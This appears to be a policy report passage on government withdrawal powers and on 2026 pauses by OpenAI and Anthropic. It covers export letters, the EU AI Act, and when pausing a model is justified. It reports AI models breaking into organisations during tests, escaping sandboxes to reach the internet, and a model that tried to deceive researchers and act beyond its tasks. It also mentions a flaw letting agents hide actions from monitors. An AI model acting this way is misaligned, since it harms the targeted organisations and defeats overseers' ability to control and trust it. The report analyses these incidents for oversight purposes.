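Anthropic's models were withdrawn too quickly, about a day after Jassy's call and before anyone outside had checked what the jailbreak could do. X acted too slowly, taking far longer to respond to harm that its users could see on their screens.

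### Who can order a withdrawal

A provider can withdraw its own hosted model at any time, subject to its contracts. A government's power to force a withdrawal varies by country, and in the United States the law is unsettled.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

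Mayer Brown sees several difficulties. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Most Fable users receive only its answers. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it. The military intelligence rule applies to specific countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

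An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government has since withdrawn the controls, so the courts may never decide whether the directive was lawful. The threat of another directive is still useful to the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government first. A company that doubts such a directive is lawful may still comply, because a court challenge takes months and the letter to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties.

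The one real advantage of an is-informed letter is speed. If attackers were using a model against power grids, a government would need to act within hours. But acting that fast also means nobody outside the department has to check the evidence first. A law could allow an emergency order but make it expire after, say, a week unless the government justified it to a judge, who could see classified material in private. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", so its complaint is about how the government used its power.

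The European Union has a more explicit power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its AI Office may first open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. Under Article 101, a provider that doesn't comply with such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

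The Act covers the EU market, so the Commission could have a model removed in Europe while users elsewhere kept it. This report counts that as a regional block, unless the provider withdraws the model everywhere. The process gives a provider more chance to answer the evidence than Anthropic had, but evaluation and dialogue take time, which would matter in an emergency.

Other laws apply to the service that spreads the harm. On 12 January, the UK regulator Ofcom began investigating X under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's restrictions three days later but kept the case open. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block a service in the UK.

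No government can use these powers to recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. One such model, Kimi K2.7, matched Fable in Anthropic's tests and remained available throughout the suspension.

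## Pausing release, training or internal use

A developer that pauses before releasing a model doesn't have to withdraw access from users, and nobody has downloaded a copy. But companies use the word "pause" for very different measures, so when judging one, it helps to know what stops, for whom, and what conditions must be met before it resumes.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused training. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the pause covered only one kind of training for models meant for release, plus one large training run. OpenAI continued to sell its existing models.

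A release pause prevents misuse most directly, because it keeps the model from the public. Outsiders don't have access to a model during training, so a training pause affects misuse only if it delays the release or gives the company time to protect the model's parameters from thieves, who could run a stolen copy without monitoring. A pause in internal use stops employees and the company's own agents from running the model. It could hinder a dishonest employee, but in 2026 companies paused internal use mainly because of what the models might do by themselves.

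### Fear of users and fear of the model

OpenAI says a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could do severe harm through cyberattacks, either at the direction of a malicious user or without one. Most of the pauses in 2026 followed unauthorised actions by models, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse.

The remedies differ too. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), but it can't cut off that access for customers who pay for an agent that browses the web. And a test of whether agents can escape from a research cluster doesn't show whether a criminal can persuade the model to help him. These pauses are better evidence of whether a company will stop, for how long, and what it will give up to do so. Some safeguards work against both dangers. OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products retrospectively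 and concluded that they would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The clearest pause over fear of misuse came in April, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Around the same time, Gizmodo reports, the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about two months later, only a week after writing that it knew of no developer with adequate safeguards, so outsiders had little chance to judge whether the company had met its own condition for release.

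There may be a second case. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. This is a weak source, a repost of a critical article. The Associated Press report of the same announcement, carried by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, mentions only a delay in training. If the repost is accurate, Anthropic doubts that its monitoring is good enough for its next models.

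### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. During pretraining, which comes earlier, the model learns from a large body of data.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be dangerous | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
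| OpenAI, largest RL run | The same | One training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra's possible ability to attack well-defended systems | Internal Astra work that lacked new controls | Different for each project | The project meets the controls |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after a test of the defences |
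| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | A release planned for October | OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Better behaviour, with no published score |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for most of the training | A manual review or a better classifier |
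| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, until January | Satisfactory progress on safety |

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face break-in was broader than its two-week pause. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each research project before letting it resume.

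The halt of 7 August had a separate trigger. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the higher of its two danger levels for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's parameters. Protecting the parameters also guards against misuse, because it makes the model harder to steal.

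The pause allowed each project to resume once it met the requirements. Eleven days later, some Astra training had met them and was going ahead, while a significant number of projects were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to safer systems. This approach disrupts less work than stopping everything and gives each team a clear reason to fix its own project, but it requires the company to judge every project correctly.

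OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 20 September, another of its models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The August requirements had not prevented this, so OpenAI paused training again. It then had teams of agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

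OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The company said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

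OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. During internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Nearly two months later, OpenAI launched a replacement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The replacement was a different version, so OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but only paused the Astra line.

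Anthropic paused some training and cyber evaluations in the summer after three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations during tests. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August under a new monitoring classifier. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated classifier. Anthropic gave no date for resuming the outside evaluations.

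The November delay is different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to improve the security and alignment of its next model and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also waits 14 days before using it in research on later models, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period like this is easy to enforce, but the model may be no safer when it ends, so Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency extend the wait.

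### When a pause should be the main tool

A provider worried about misuse should make a pause its main tool when four conditions hold together:

1. The harm would be severe and hard to reverse.
2. It could come faster than the provider's response time to a failed safeguard.
3. The provider can't separate misusers from other users.
4. Stopping removes a capability that people can't get elsewhere.

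The argument for a pause works by ruling out cases where it would be unnecessary or achieve little. If the harm can be undone, intervening at later steps of the Misuse Chain may be enough. If the harm is slow, the provider can catch it through monitoring. If the provider can identify the misusers, it can exclude them and keep serving everyone else. If people can get the capability elsewhere, pausing one model protects hardly anyone.

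| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that doesn't | What to do if only this condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and hard to reverse | Help with a virus that spreads between people | Advertising spam that a marketplace can delete | Filter requests, ban accounts and clean up |
| Faster than the response time | An agent that attacks a power grid within hours | A novice's weapons project that takes months | Offer the model, monitor it, and restrict it if safeguards fail |
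| Misusers inseparable from others | A burglar and an administrator asking from new personal accounts | A testing firm with proof of its client's consent | Tiered access |
| Unavailable elsewhere | The hacking ability of Mythos Preview in April 2026 | The bug-finding that Amazon's Fable 5 jailbreak unlocked | Help defenders, and seek a joint halt with other developers |

Whether a provider can respond before harm occurs depends on its own speed as well as on the attack. An eight-month weapons project leaves enough time for a company that repairs a jailbreak in one month, but not for one that takes as long to notice a failure as Anthropic did with its contractors' missing classifiers. A provider can therefore sometimes avoid a pause by noticing and fixing failures faster.

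When monitoring its own models, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Hugging Face attack went on over a weekend, so a pause within an hour would have been soon enough to stop most of it, but an hour would still be too long for data theft by an agent.

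A provider may be able to tell attackers from legitimate users in some groups but not others. In April, Anthropic had no good way to pick out attackers among the public, but it could choose its Glasswing partners, so it needed to pause release only to the public. A pause that covers everybody may shut out defenders the provider could have vetted, which is also a reason to ask whom a pause covers.

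The last condition may be only partly met. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Terra, another Critical-level model, in October to developers and to users on several paid plans, at $1 per million input tokens. If a rival now withheld an equally capable model, people who would have misused it could turn to Terra, but they would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The pause would still prevent some misuse if the rival's safeguards were weaker than OpenAI's. It would prevent much less if the alternative were an open-weight model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

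The four conditions also don't cover how the provider will use the pause. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new hosted model in six months. If the provider needs three months to build good safeguards, it can pause for that long and release the model safely before attackers have an alternative. If it needs nine months, attackers will have the open-weight model for the last three, while defenders who need the hosted service are still waiting. A provider that pauses should therefore have a plan for the work, and should reconsider the pause when a comparable model appears.

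Few real cases clearly meet all four conditions. Biological weapons can cause severe enough harm but often act slowly, while many cyberattacks are fast but reversible. The case for a pause is probably strongest for a new model that can attack critical infrastructure without human help, during the months before other developers catch up. Even then, the provider has to compare the extra misuse a pause would prevent with the extra legitimate use it would stop.

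### What defenders and rivals do meanwhile

A pause also keeps the model from people who would use it to repair software. OpenAI acknowledged that even its partial limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Companies can reduce this loss by exempting protective work. OpenAI moved safety research to its new systems first, and Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait. But exemptions inside a company don't help outside organisations such as hospitals, and early access for partners reaches few of the organisations that need protection.

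Rivals may also continue their own work during a pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a delay of the same length may now hold back about twice as much progress.

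This objection is weaker for pauses prompted by a model's own actions. If OpenAI stops its agents from breaking into other companies, it prevents those break-ins whatever Google does. But someone who wants to misuse a model can take their request to Google, so the effectiveness of a pause meant to prevent misuse depends much more on what rivals offer.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic want common rules. In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements. Two months later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers have to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, this would keep companies from falling behind because they put safety first. Anthropic's Amodei wants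 a law that blocks training or deployment beyond certain thresholds unless safety has improved too.

Such rules would make a pause more useful, but they have problems. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that big developers can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules, and that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who enforce them. A US law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates they are at most six to 12 months behind, so a pause by every American company could gain months, but probably not years.

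OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may track general ability, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. A threshold based on tests of specific dangerous abilities would be more relevant to misuse.

### Who decides that it is safe to resume

Restart conditions are often vague. Anthropic, for example, will start pretraining when it is satisfied with its progress, and outsiders can't check whether a company is satisfied. The conditions for OpenAI's Astra projects in August were more concrete, because whether a project runs in an isolated environment is a yes-or-no question.

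A company pausing release for fear of misuse could set a similar test. It might promise to wait until its monitor catches 95% of a hidden set of harmful requests with no more than a stated number of false alarms, and until outside testers have spent 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. These figures are only illustrations. One advantage of a vague target is that it is harder to train safeguards just to pass it. A company with a fixed target could reduce this risk by hiding the test set from its developers and letting outsiders run the test.

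Passing a test doesn't prove that a system is safe. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal the behaviour behind its security incidents, and that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release. A company should therefore expect to pause more than once, as OpenAI had to, and should resume in reversible steps.

Commercial pressure is a reason to distrust a company's own judgement about when to resume. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Altman and Brockman say the September pause also hurt the company's competitive position. OpenAI was seeking new investment at a $1.25 trillion valuation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, two days before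 Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI had strong reasons to want the model released, though this doesn't show that it released the model too early.

Investors don't always punish delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a six-week delay. This is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price that day and six weeks is a short delay.

The people who can overrule a launch mostly work inside the company too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has an effective right to halt releases. Such a right is useful only if the committee hears about problems in time and is willing to use it. Amodei has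 proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. This would at least give someone without a stake in the launch the information to object.

### What the companies had promised

OpenAI's framework sets two tests for the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is whether a model can exploit unknown flaws of every severity without human help. OpenAI found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws on its own, though not necessarily flaws of every severity. The second is whether a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. If a model meets either test, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

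It is uncertain when this duty began. One expert told Fortune (2026) in July that, on a plain reading, the models that attacked Hugging Face had already reached the Critical level, because they combined several unknown flaws without human direction. This is disputable, because the attack may not have involved flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about it.

OpenAI acted on Astra more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical, which was more cautious than waiting for certainty. But it stopped only the work that lacked new controls, while a reader told of a halt to "further development" might have expected all training of Astra to stop. OpenAI probably kept to the letter of its rule, which requires it to specify safeguards, because it listed new controls on the day it announced the danger. This condition is weak because specifying a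 safeguard takes much less time than building it.

OpenAI was also revising its framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite had begun by 18 August. OpenAI had good reason to revise the 2025 version, which did not account for how dangerous training itself could become. But it could also use the rewrite to loosen the rules, and the Critical label no longer halts development for long. With Terra, OpenAI reused the protections it had built for Astra and sold the model widely.

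Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. It removed that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer would do little good if others continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

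Anthropic has still paused several times since replacing its pledge, and OpenAI, which kept its rule, also paused only part of its work. The year's events therefore don't show that a written promise makes much difference to short pauses. A promise would matter more if good safeguards took a year to build and a rival was a month behind. Anthropic's old pledge applied even when a rival was close, but its new policy makes an exception for that case. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but he also calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.
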